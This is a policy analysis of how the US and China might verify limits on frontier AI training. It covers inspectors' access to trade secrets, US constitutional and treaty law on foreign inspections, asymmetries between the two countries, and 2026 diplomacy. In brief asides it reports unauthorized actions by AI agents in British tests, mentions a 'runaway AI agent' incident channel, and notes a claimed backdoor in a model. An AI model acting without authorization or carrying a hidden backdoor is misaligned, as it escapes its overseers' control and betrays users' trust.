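American accusations that Chinese companies copy models through their outputs also give the argument some support. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. She also called it far from the only factor. IFP wants Congress and several federal agencies to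 help companies stop distillation of their models.

But distillation gives a rival much less than Whole-Lab Inspection would. The rival sees the model's answers but not its weights or training code, and still has to train its own model. It can't query a model it can't access, and the developer can close suspicious accounts. An inspector with access to the code could read the method directly, even for an unreleased model.

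How much a company would lose through inspections depends on how quickly and reliably a rival could steal the same secrets without them. Suppose a new training method stays valuable for 18 months. If a rival has a 90% chance of stealing it after one month, the company can expect to keep it to itself for about three months. If the rival has only a 30% chance of stealing it after nine months, the company can expect more than 15 months. Inspectors who read the code on the first day could reduce either figure to almost nothing. AI Frontiers is right that little would be lost in the first case, but it gives no figures to show that real companies are in that position.

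Spies often steal only part of a secret. They may get a file without the notes that explain it, while an inspector could ask the engineer who wrote the file. A state that wants to deny the theft has to limit how many of its own engineers know about the stolen material, which makes the material harder to use. A victim that discovers the theft can fix the weakness and prosecute the people involved. A company that lost a secret through an agreed inspection would have no weakness to fix, and its own government would have approved the access.

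The commentary also compares its plan to the inspections in which Russians and Americans counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors could count warheads without seeing their design, so their work was more like counting chips than reading a company's code and work logs. Kowitt and colleagues note that arms treaties focused on missiles and bombers partly because inspectors could not examine the warheads themselves without exposing secrets.

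AI Frontiers presents Whole-Lab Inspection partly as a way to gain time while the two countries develop better technology. They could narrow the inspectors' access later, but inspectors would still remember what they had read. The countries could instead start with chip counts, power meters and a few narrow questions, then add more access as they tested each protection. They would be less certain of each other's compliance in the meantime, but they would not have given away their secrets.

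## Does US law allow foreign inspectors into private facilities?

US law has allowed foreign inspectors into private chemical plants since 1998, when Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Federal officials escort the inspectors, and if the owner refuses entry, the government has to get a warrant from an American judge. Congress has passed no such law for data centers, and some proposed AI inspections would go much further than the chemical ones.

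Soon after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, Koplow (1988) concluded in *Arms Control Inspection* that the Constitution would allow many of the inspections then under discussion, allow others only with a warrant, and prohibit some. The same is probably true of the proposed inspections of AI data centers.

### Who has to approve an agreement

The president can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it.

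The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, after heavy lobbying by the chemical industry. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions and dropped five others that would have kept the president from ratifying the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. Clinton (1997), in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, promised the next day to carry out all 28. Several of the conditions in the resolution, published by the U.S. Senate (1997), would probably reappear in any debate about AI inspections:

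- If an owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant first.
- No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and the OPCW does not waive that person's immunity within 270 days, the United States withholds half of its yearly contribution until the matter is settled.
- Nothing in the treaty requires or authorizes any action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States".

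Another condition requires the president to urgently seek a challenge inspection if he determines that a country's violation threatens American security. A president who doesn't want an inspection can avoid this requirement by not making the formal determination.

A president who lacks the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty can make an international agreement in other ways. The National Constitution Center notes that most US agreements with other countries are not formal treaties, though lawyers still dispute whether major ones must be.

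One alternative to a treaty is a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses of Congress approve by ordinary majorities, although the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on missiles with the Soviet Union this way. In 1997 the Senate declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American armaments only as treaties, but this was a statement of intent that a later Senate could ignore. A limit on commercial AI training also might not count as a limit on armaments. The argument that it would is stronger if the agreement also covers the Pentagon's clusters.

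The other alternative is a sole executive agreement, which the president signs without Congress. The United States and the Soviet Union made one in 1989 to exchange data and test chemical inspections, and the Soviet visits to American plants before 1991 appear to have taken place under it. Under such an agreement, a president could open federal data centers to inspectors and arrange visits to companies that consented. The agreement could not make refusal a crime or give judges a new power to issue warrants. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not, on his own authority, make state courts follow an international obligation that Congress had not implemented.

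Even with a treaty, Congress usually has to pass a separate law before inspectors can enter private property. It passed the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty, and the Commerce Department received authority to seek warrants only in June 1999. The Additional Protocol, which gave the IAEA more access to American civilian nuclear sites, took longer. The United States signed it in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and it took effect in 2009. If American companies could not resume frontier training until inspectors had a legal right to enter, a similar delay would keep their largest clusters from training for years. A congressional-executive agreement could avoid the need for a separate law by putting the approval and the inspection powers in one act.

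### When inspectors need a warrant

An international agreement cannot override constitutional rights, however the US government approves it. The Supreme Court said so in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about an agreement that let military courts try the civilian wives of American servicemen. The most relevant protection here is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. It protects businesses as well as homes, and it would almost certainly apply to searches by foreign inspectors who entered under a federal law with federal escorts.

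In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector tried to inspect an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business, but the agency's selection process had picked it. The owner refused entry without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but held that the government only had to show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, not that the business had likely broken the law. Lawyers call this an administrative warrant.

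The Supreme Court allows searches without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, reasoning that people who go into these businesses know to expect inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police found stolen vehicles during an inspection, the Court set three requirements for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, surprise inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit when, where and what officers may inspect, as a warrant would.

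Data centers would have trouble qualifying as a closely regulated industry. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, despite the many rules they follow, because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Most data centers resemble hotels in this respect, since they rent space to customers and keep records of who used it.

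Frontier training has a better claim to be the fifth industry open to warrantless inspection. If Congress found it dangerous enough to halt, and then licensed the few sites that could resume, the government could compare those sites to gun dealers. It could also argue that inspections must be a surprise, since 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. But the Court in *Patel* warned against expanding the exception until warrants are no longer the rule, and a new licensing law would lack the long history of regulation that supported some of the earlier cases, so a cautious Congress would require warrants.

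*Patel* also suggests a way to keep logs from being deleted. The Court said that officers who reasonably suspect a hotel of planning to alter its register can guard the register until a judge holds a hearing. An AI law could let American officials secure logs and saved models in the same way while a judge considered a warrant.

Permanent monitoring is harder to authorize than visits. Warrants for chemical weapons inspections set the earliest and latest times of each inspection, whereas resident inspectors and network taps would be in the facility every day. Congress would probably have to make accepting them a condition of a training license, as it has done with inspectors at nuclear power plants.

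### Trade secrets and the right to keep people out

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property of this kind. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about them. The Court ruled that disclosure could be a taking if the data was submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted later, because it had applied for a license knowing that the agency might use and disclose the data.

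The same reasoning could apply to a law on resuming AI training. If the law specified in advance what inspectors would see, a company that applied for permission to train would have a weak claim to compensation for that access. However, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides and refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit for which farmers had to give up their property rights. The government would compare frontier training to the pesticides, but a company with a harmless medical model would argue that the raisins are the closer comparison.

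In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule was a taking of property because it let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court also said that the government can generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a license. A requirement to admit resident inspectors is therefore easier to defend against a takings claim at a site that needs a license to train than at an ordinary, unlicensed data center.

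These cases determine who pays, and they would not usually stop an inspection. Money is a poor remedy for a leaked secret, because a secret that competitors know is no longer worth much. Rotunda (1998), a law professor, objected to a suggestion that owners should be able to claim damages for an unconstitutional chemical inspection but not ask a court to prevent it, arguing that Congress cannot take away the courts' power to rule on whether a search is constitutional.

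Owners also had reason to worry that nobody would be held accountable if an inspector stole trade secrets. International officials usually have immunity from local courts, and the OPCW can dock an inspector's pay or fire them but cannot send them to prison. Carnahan (1991), in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, recommended that the organization waive immunity whenever a government had credible evidence of industrial espionage. He also warned that inspectors would become timid if hosts could easily prosecute them, perhaps with fabricated evidence.

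In 1998, Congress made the United States liable if an inspector takes or reveals a company's secrets. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the company can sue the federal government, which cannot claim immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which officials seek redress through diplomacy. It must then produce enough evidence to make a leak plausible, after which the government has to disprove it. The court considers, among other things, whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This factor would help an AI company whose training method turned up at a foreign competitor.

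Under the U.S. Code, an inspector who willfully discloses protected information can also go to prison for up to five years. If the United States has to pay because of an inspector, that inspector and any foreign company that knowingly helped with the leak face sanctions for at least ten years. A government that encouraged the leak faces sanctions for at least five years, though the president can waive them.

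These rules would be much more expensive to apply to AI. A few leaked methods could be worth billions of dollars, and taxpayers would cover the loss unless the US government recovered it from the other country. Sanctions against China over a leak could also end the agreement they were meant to protect.

### Can a foreign inspector exercise federal power?

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates senior "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint junior officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court said that anyone appointed to exercise "significant authority" under federal law is an officer.

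Yoo (1998), in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, argued that international chemical weapons inspectors exercised the authority of federal officers without being appointed as the Constitution requires. They chose which plants to visit, decided what to examine and questioned employees, and federal law would punish anyone who obstructed them. But no American official had hired them or could fire them, so voters could not hold anyone responsible if the inspectors abused their power.

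The Justice Department had taken the opposite view in a 1996 opinion by Walter Dellinger, reprinted as *The "Dellinger Memorandum"* (2000). It concluded that the clause covers only federal employees. Its best example was *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), about a merchant whom customs officials had picked to value imported goods. His valuation was final for both the government and the importer, but the Court held that he was not an officer, because he had been chosen for a single case and had no lasting position.

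Yoo replied that this reading would let Congress escape the Appointments Clause by giving power to outsiders. Congress could, for instance, have let a private campaign group regulate elections. The Justice Department later partly agreed with him. Its opinion *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) dropped the employment test and defined an office as a continuing position with some of the federal government's sovereign power, which mainly means the power to bind the government or private parties. The opinion did not settle whether other parts of the Constitution limit giving power to people outside the government.

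The Supreme Court currently uses a similar test, under which an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority (Congressional Research Service, *The Appointments Clause*, 2026). No court appears to have applied this test to arms inspectors.

Under these tests, a foreign inspector who visits for a few days to count chips is probably not an officer, because the visit is temporary and the inspector only reports what is there. Resident inspectors hold something closer to a continuing position. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes further still by giving Chinese inspectors a veto over American training runs, which lets them forbid a private company to use its own computers and is more power than any chemical inspector has over a plant.

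Congress could reduce the problem by having an American official issue the permits. Foreign inspectors would give their findings to that official, and under the 2007 opinion a purely advisory position is not an office. The United States could promise China not to approve a training run that inspectors had rejected. If the official approved one anyway, the United States would violate the agreement, but the company would still answer to its own government. A court might object if the official had no real choice.

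Yoo also suggested that inspectors could enter under voluntary contracts with each site, or that the government could agree not to use what the inspectors found to prosecute the owner. Contracts would suit the few large companies that want to resume training, but they would not get inspectors into a suspected secret site whose owner refused to sign.

### How the 1998 act works

The 1998 act gives foreign inspectors less power than Yoo feared when he wrote. Federal officials have to ask the owner's permission before every inspection, and the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". What happens next depends on the type of inspection:

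| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **Warrant needed if the owner refuses** | Administrative | Criminal |
| **What the government must show** | The treaty covers the site, and the OPCW chose it under the agreed procedures | Probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law |
| **Notice to the owner** | Within six hours of the OPCW's notice to Washington, or as soon as possible afterwards | Whenever the government decides |

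The judge normally hears only the government's side. If the paperwork for a routine inspection is in order, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who willfully obstructs the inspection once the government has a warrant breaks the law, and federal courts can order them to comply.

An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The U.S. Code bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, which reassures owners that the visit won't turn into a search for other offenses. The president can object to individual inspectors, and no court can review the objection. Inspectors may not look at financial, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. An AI agreement that regulated training methods would have to require access to research data, because that is mainly what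 inspectors would need to check.

Under US warrant rules, random inspections are easier to authorize than inspections based on accusations. Inspectors need only an administrative warrant to visit a randomly selected site, but they need probable cause if they are visiting because another government suspects a violation. That government may be unwilling to share its intelligence with an American judge.

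Monitoring equipment may not provide probable cause either. Suppose that inspectors used Kimpson and colleagues' power-meter method, with its 96% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and that one five-minute period in 1,000 contained secret training. The share of alarms that were real would be

(0.96 × 0.001) ÷ (0.96 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

Courts have never set a percentage for probable cause, but a judge could easily find 9% too low. Repeated alarms would be stronger evidence, unless harmless machinery was causing them all. An AI law could avoid this problem by treating an alarm as a neutral reason for a follow-up visit, which might require only an administrative warrant.

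The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country take account of its constitutional duties on searches and property, as Yoo notes. If a judge refused a warrant for a challenge inspection, the treaty's managed-access rules would still require the United States to address the accusation in some other way.

### Exceptions that other countries can copy

The act also contains two exceptions that the treaty does not. Under the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if he decides the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. And no sample may leave the country for analysis, although the treaty provides for a network of approved laboratories abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that supporters of the treaty called these provisions "treaty-breaking" and lobbied to change them. Both were still in the Code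 in 2025.

Washington would find it hard to object if another country passed the same law. The wording requires no evidence of a threat, so a government could use it to hide a violation as easily as to protect a legitimate secret. A ban on sending samples abroad also means that the inspected country provides the laboratory. A similar ban on sending AI logs or saved models abroad would leave inspectors dependent on computers inside the country they were checking.

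The US Additional Protocol contains an exception that the United States negotiated openly with the IAEA. It denies the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance" and to places and information connected with them, and the US government decides what qualifies. For other sites, the 2006 law implementing the protocol generally requires the owner's consent or an administrative warrant.

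The exception did little damage to nuclear inspections, because everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. President Johnson offered in 1967 to accept inspections of civilian sites mainly to show other countries that their nuclear industries would not be at a disadvantage. The IAEA was not relying on those inspections to limit the American arsenal. Under an AI agreement, however, the United States would be one of the two countries whose compliance mattered most.

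Suppose a country with 4 million H100-equivalents excluded 5% of them from inspection on security grounds. Those 200,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days. If its rival claimed the same exception, each country would have enough uninspected computing power to train a frontier model, and inspecting the other 95% would prove little.

An agreement could limit the damage by capping the number of chips each side may exclude from inspection and requiring other checks on those chips. Inspectors might count the chips before losing access to a site, then measure the site's power use from outside.

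### One data center with military customers

Suppose a cloud company runs a campus with 100,000 H100-equivalents. An AI developer rents 80,000 of them to train a model. Hospitals and other businesses rent 15,000, and a defense contractor rents 5,000 in a separate hall. A team that includes Chinese inspectors arrives for a routine visit under a law modeled on the 1998 act.

The cloud company can let the inspectors into the corridors and show them the chip register, but it probably can't consent to a search on its tenants' behalf. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not give police permission to search a guest's room. Federal law also generally bars cloud companies that serve the public from disclosing the contents of customers' files without consent or a legal order. The inspectors would therefore need the developer's agreement or a warrant to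 see its code. They should have no reason to open the hospitals' files if power readings and chip counts can account for the chips the hospitals use.

The defense contractor refuses entry, and the president supports the refusal. Under the 1998 wording, he can refuse an inspection of the "facility", which could mean the whole campus. One military tenant would keep inspectors away from 95,000 civilian chips, and a company that disliked inspections would have a reason to find one. The Additional Protocol's wording is better because it excludes particular activities and the places and information connected with them. The president could close the contractor's hall to inspectors and leave the others open. But if all the tenants shared one set of logs, he could argue that the logs were also connected with military work. The operator would therefore need to keep separate records from the start.

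How much the closed hall matters depends on the training limit. In 30 days, 5,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for five runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. If the limit were 10²⁶ instead, the same chips would need about 19 months to reach it, so inspectors could probably tolerate one closed hall if they could confirm that no fast cable linked it to the rest of the campus. But twenty such halls working together could reach 10²⁶ in a month.

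Export rules could also restrict what foreign inspectors learn in the halls that are open to them. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Looking around a building counts only if it reveals controlled technology. An inspector could therefore count racks without a license, but the developer might need one before letting a Chinese inspector read its training code or having an engineer explain how the system worked. That would depend on which code and technology the department controlled at the time. In January 2025 the department issued a rule to control the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The State Department has separate rules for military technical data, and its policy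 is to refuse exports of such data to China.

The Commerce Department's export regulations already contain an exception for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the department could write a similar one for AI inspections without waiting for Congress. Companies would want it in writing before the first visit, because without it an engineer who answered an inspector's question, as the inspection law required, could violate the export rules.

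## Would China and the United States be giving up the same things?

Even under identical rules, China and the United States would give up different things by admitting inspectors. Outsiders know less about Chinese data centers, so American inspectors would probably learn more from a visit, and China would probably give up more by allowing a count of its chips. But Chinese inspectors could find more valuable secrets, because American companies have the strongest models and don't release the weights. A review of training code would therefore probably be a bigger concession for the United States.

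### What outsiders can already see

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that data centers and their power supplies are visible from outside in both countries. In the United States, researchers can also compare satellite photographs with public documents. Developers apply for building permits, power companies file plans with state regulators, and listed companies tell investors about large leases and capital spending. Local reporters and opponents of construction read these documents and go to hearings.

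China has public records too. Alibaba publishes accounts for foreign investors, and local governments advertise projects and invite bids for equipment. But officials can remove a notice that reveals too much, and local newspapers rarely press for details of a sensitive site. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on satellite images, and it is uncertain how much these can reveal. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the evidence that outsiders can detect a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single study, and researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment.

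Chinese companies have sometimes been more open about the training itself. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model said that the final run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections for the Chinese market, for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. The model trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text and used 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each fragment. With the rule of thumb for training runs, that gives

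6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported, the training computation implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is plausible. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included no comparable figures. But DeepSeek chose what to publish, and its chip-hour total left out earlier research and experiments, which an inspector would also want to know about.

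### Published weights

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how Chinese companies let customers download many of their leading models for free, while the leading American developers keep their best weights closed. An inspector would have no reason to steal weights that anyone can download, so if weights were the only secret, American companies would have more to lose from inspections.

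Companies publish weights only after they finish a model, and inspectors might find its unreleased successor on the cluster. The published file also doesn't include the training code, the data or the record of failed experiments. An outsider can count the weights but can't estimate the size of the training run unless the developer discloses how much text it used. Nor can an outsider learn from published weights what a military laboratory trained for itself.

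Chinese AI companies are also becoming less open. In November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. Some experts had already read a July speech by President Xi Jinping as a hint that Beijing might restrict open models if they caused security problems. One closed model isn't a national policy, and Moonshot had released the weights of its Kimi K3 that summer. But an inspection agreement might last for years, so its negotiators shouldn't assume that Chinese companies will keep releasing the weights of their best models.

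### Who is ahead, and in what

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close China's Kimi K3 had come to the American models. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The gap in chips is wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), though he was defending American export controls and so had a reason to stress the gap. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI clusters found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China, which suggests a ratio of about five to one. The survey covered only a small part of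 the world's AI computing and is now out of date.

American companies would have more to fear from a review of code, because the leader usually has more methods worth stealing. But Chinese developers could lose valuable methods too. They have fewer chips, which gives them a strong reason to find methods that save computation. An American company with five times as many chips could use such a method to train much larger models.

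A chip register would be more awkward for China than for the United States. Most American clusters use chips that Nvidia sells worldwide, with published specifications. A Chinese register would show how many chips China's own factories produce, and inspectors would have to learn the speed of those chips in order to count them in H100-equivalents. The register might also list chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, and investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers. Washington would learn which of its restrictions were working and which to tighten. The agreement could forbid this use of the register, but Beijing would struggle to tell whether American officials had complied.

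The chip restrictions also affect where inspectors would need to go. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Inspecting every data center in China would miss the training Chinese companies did abroad, so the countries hosting those data centers would have to admit inspectors too.

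### Who can talk

In the United States, people outside the federal government regularly expose what AI companies are doing. Employees signed the July letter on pacing the frontier, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and campaigners have sued to obtain the government's secret framework for testing models. In 2025 the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th of 180 countries and China 178th. Telling a journalist about a secret training run would be much more dangerous for a Chinese engineer than for an American one.

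Chinese experts discuss AI safety in public. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) describes unauthorized actions by AI agents in British tests. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that staff from Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October. But Xiao says direct contact between Chinese and American researchers is increasingly limited. She wants researchers to be able to meet without worrying that it will make later travel harder.

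The US government has become more secretive about AI as well. In June, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing office to pause publication of its evaluations, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to Pentagon agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified military networks. That use is inference rather than training, but Chinese inspectors would want to confirm that nobody was also training models on those networks.

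The differences add up roughly as follows:

| What inspectors might learn about | Where outsiders already know more | Who would probably lose more |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and power supplies | United States | China |
| Number and quality of chips | United States | China |
| Weights of leading models | China | United States |
| Training methods | China, for some released models | United States |
| Plans and problems inside companies | United States | China |

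The last column is a judgment about 2026. It could change if Chinese companies stop publishing weights or take the lead in a kind of training.

### China's record with inspectors

In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and the ship spent weeks at sea in and around the Persian Gulf while the two governments argued. They eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi and Chinese officials, with American experts advising the Saudis, found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologize and said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

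Beijing still accepted a search by a third country. But the Yinhe incident gave Chinese officials a lasting example of a false accusation that had very few consequences for the accuser. They would probably want an AI agreement to penalize baseless inspection requests, or at least provide a way to block them.

China had worried about such requests before the Yinhe incident. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, it declared that countries must not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. In the nuclear test ban talks from 1994 to 1996, China wanted inspections to require approval from two thirds of the executive council, while the United States wanted them to be easier to start. They compromised on requiring approval from 30 of the council's 51 members.

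Abstaining helps the accuser under the chemical treaty but helps the accused under the test ban, because there the accuser needs 30 votes in favor. Beijing would probably prefer the test-ban rule for AI. That rule has never been used in a real case, because the test ban has not taken effect.

When China signed the nuclear test ban, it said it would oppose the use of espionage or human intelligence to abuse the right to verify. American designs for AI inspections rely heavily on insiders disclosing what they know. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which China might call recruiting spies.

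China has accepted several hundred routine OPCW inspections of its chemical plants and former weapons production facilities. The inspectors have also checked the destruction of chemical weapons that Japanese forces left in China during the Second World War, so China has gained something from their presence.

China offered some of its civilian nuclear sites for IAEA inspection in 1985, and the resulting agreement took effect in 1989. In 2002, China became the first of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force. But the protocol mainly concerns China's nuclear dealings with other countries, and the IAEA chooses which sites to inspect from a list that China provides.

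This record is good evidence that Beijing will admit foreign inspectors to industrial sites under agreed rules, but weak evidence that it would admit them to sites at the center of military competition with the United States. China has long declined to publish the size of its nuclear arsenal and has argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first. A country with fewer weapons may benefit when its rival is unsure how many it has, and a country with fewer chips could be reluctant to have them counted for the same reason.

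### Secrecy laws

Chinese law makes it dangerous for a company or employee to answer an inspector's questions without official permission. Since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to include much of the information a frontier laboratory holds. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

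None of these laws prevents Beijing from admitting inspectors. Officials can approve a transfer of data or declassify a document, and a treaty could require them to. In the United States, an owner who refuses entry can make the government seek a warrant from a judge. A Chinese company would have much less protection against inspectors its government wanted to admit.

Chinese law would hinder honest interviews more than it would hinder inspectors' access to data centers. An engineer might confirm a false official account because contradicting it could be a crime. Beijing could promise immunity to anyone who answered an inspector's questions, but the engineer would have to trust Beijing to keep that promise after the inspectors left. Interviews in China would therefore be less reliable than those in the United States unless another source, such as a power meter or a network tap, backed them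 up. American employees could also face pressure from their employers and from secrecy rules on classified work, but they could turn to independent courts and a free press.

### What the two governments said in 2026

The newsletter aisafetychina reports that after President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's most important achievements. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, when they held talks in Geneva and later agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

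Neither side went on to offer a halt. Bessent told a public event on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was predicting what China would do, and did not describe any proposal that Beijing had turned down. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the remark leaves room for the United States to reconsider if China cooperates, but the remark could equally be a reason not to ask China at all. Xiao wrote the same month that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, so outsiders had little evidence about what China would accept.

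The state broadcaster CCTV had published two principles for the talks shortly before Bessent spoke. One was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The other was that the United States must first prove that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies". CCTV asked whether Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict its models.

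Many observers took CCTV's post as a signal of Beijing's conditions, though a broadcaster's commentary doesn't bind the government. The first principle in the post would be hard to apply to a limit on training, since the same run can produce a better product and a more dangerous model. In the second, CCTV demands outside checks on American companies but doesn't offer the same for Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of that demand, partly because an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. That seems too generous, since China will have no part in the audits.

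When Xi visited Washington later in September, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Both governments then announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", its name for AI, but did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

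On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

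Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on safety, but it is a weak source for a diplomatic commitment. A rule about military decisions would be very hard to check in a data center, because it concerns how commanders use a finished model.

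### Did they discuss inspections?

Neither government has said that the leaders discussed data-center inspections in Beijing, Washington or Shenzhen. The leaders may have done so in private, but nothing they announced requires either country to let in the other's officials. An incident channel lets a government warn its rival about a runaway AI agent, but the rival still has to take the warning on trust.

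The two sides have come closest to a shared interest in testing finished models. Bessent spoke of exchanging test methods, and the Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint tests would give officials from both countries practice working together on sensitive technology, but they wouldn't show what else had been trained on a cluster. The tests could begin with Chinese models whose weights are already public, which would expose few secrets.

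Neither government has an office that could run an inspection agreement. Asia Society finds that the officials who understand frontier models are not the ones with the authority to commit their country. The White House removed the new head of the Commerce Department's testing office after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China divides responsibility for frontier models among several ministries, the security services and the armed forces, and no body has clear authority to evaluate the models' risks.

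### The paper by American, European and Chinese researchers

Independent researchers have discussed verification more openly than their governments. On 24 November Shih and colleagues published a paper on how the United States and China might verify commitments on frontier AI. Its 12 authors include Wang Dong of Peking University, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

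The paper examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, somebody could check the claim that "this cluster performed no run above 10²⁶ FLOP in June", but not "we will train responsibly". The paper also discusses three approaches that could work together, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Audits and interviews seem to fit the first, zero-knowledge proofs the second, and power meters or network taps the third.

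The paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. This discussion may be the most useful part for negotiators, because suspicion is already high. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in the model.

The paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a common vocabulary and a list of open problems, but not that either government would accept the result. It calls for more work with public authorities and industry.

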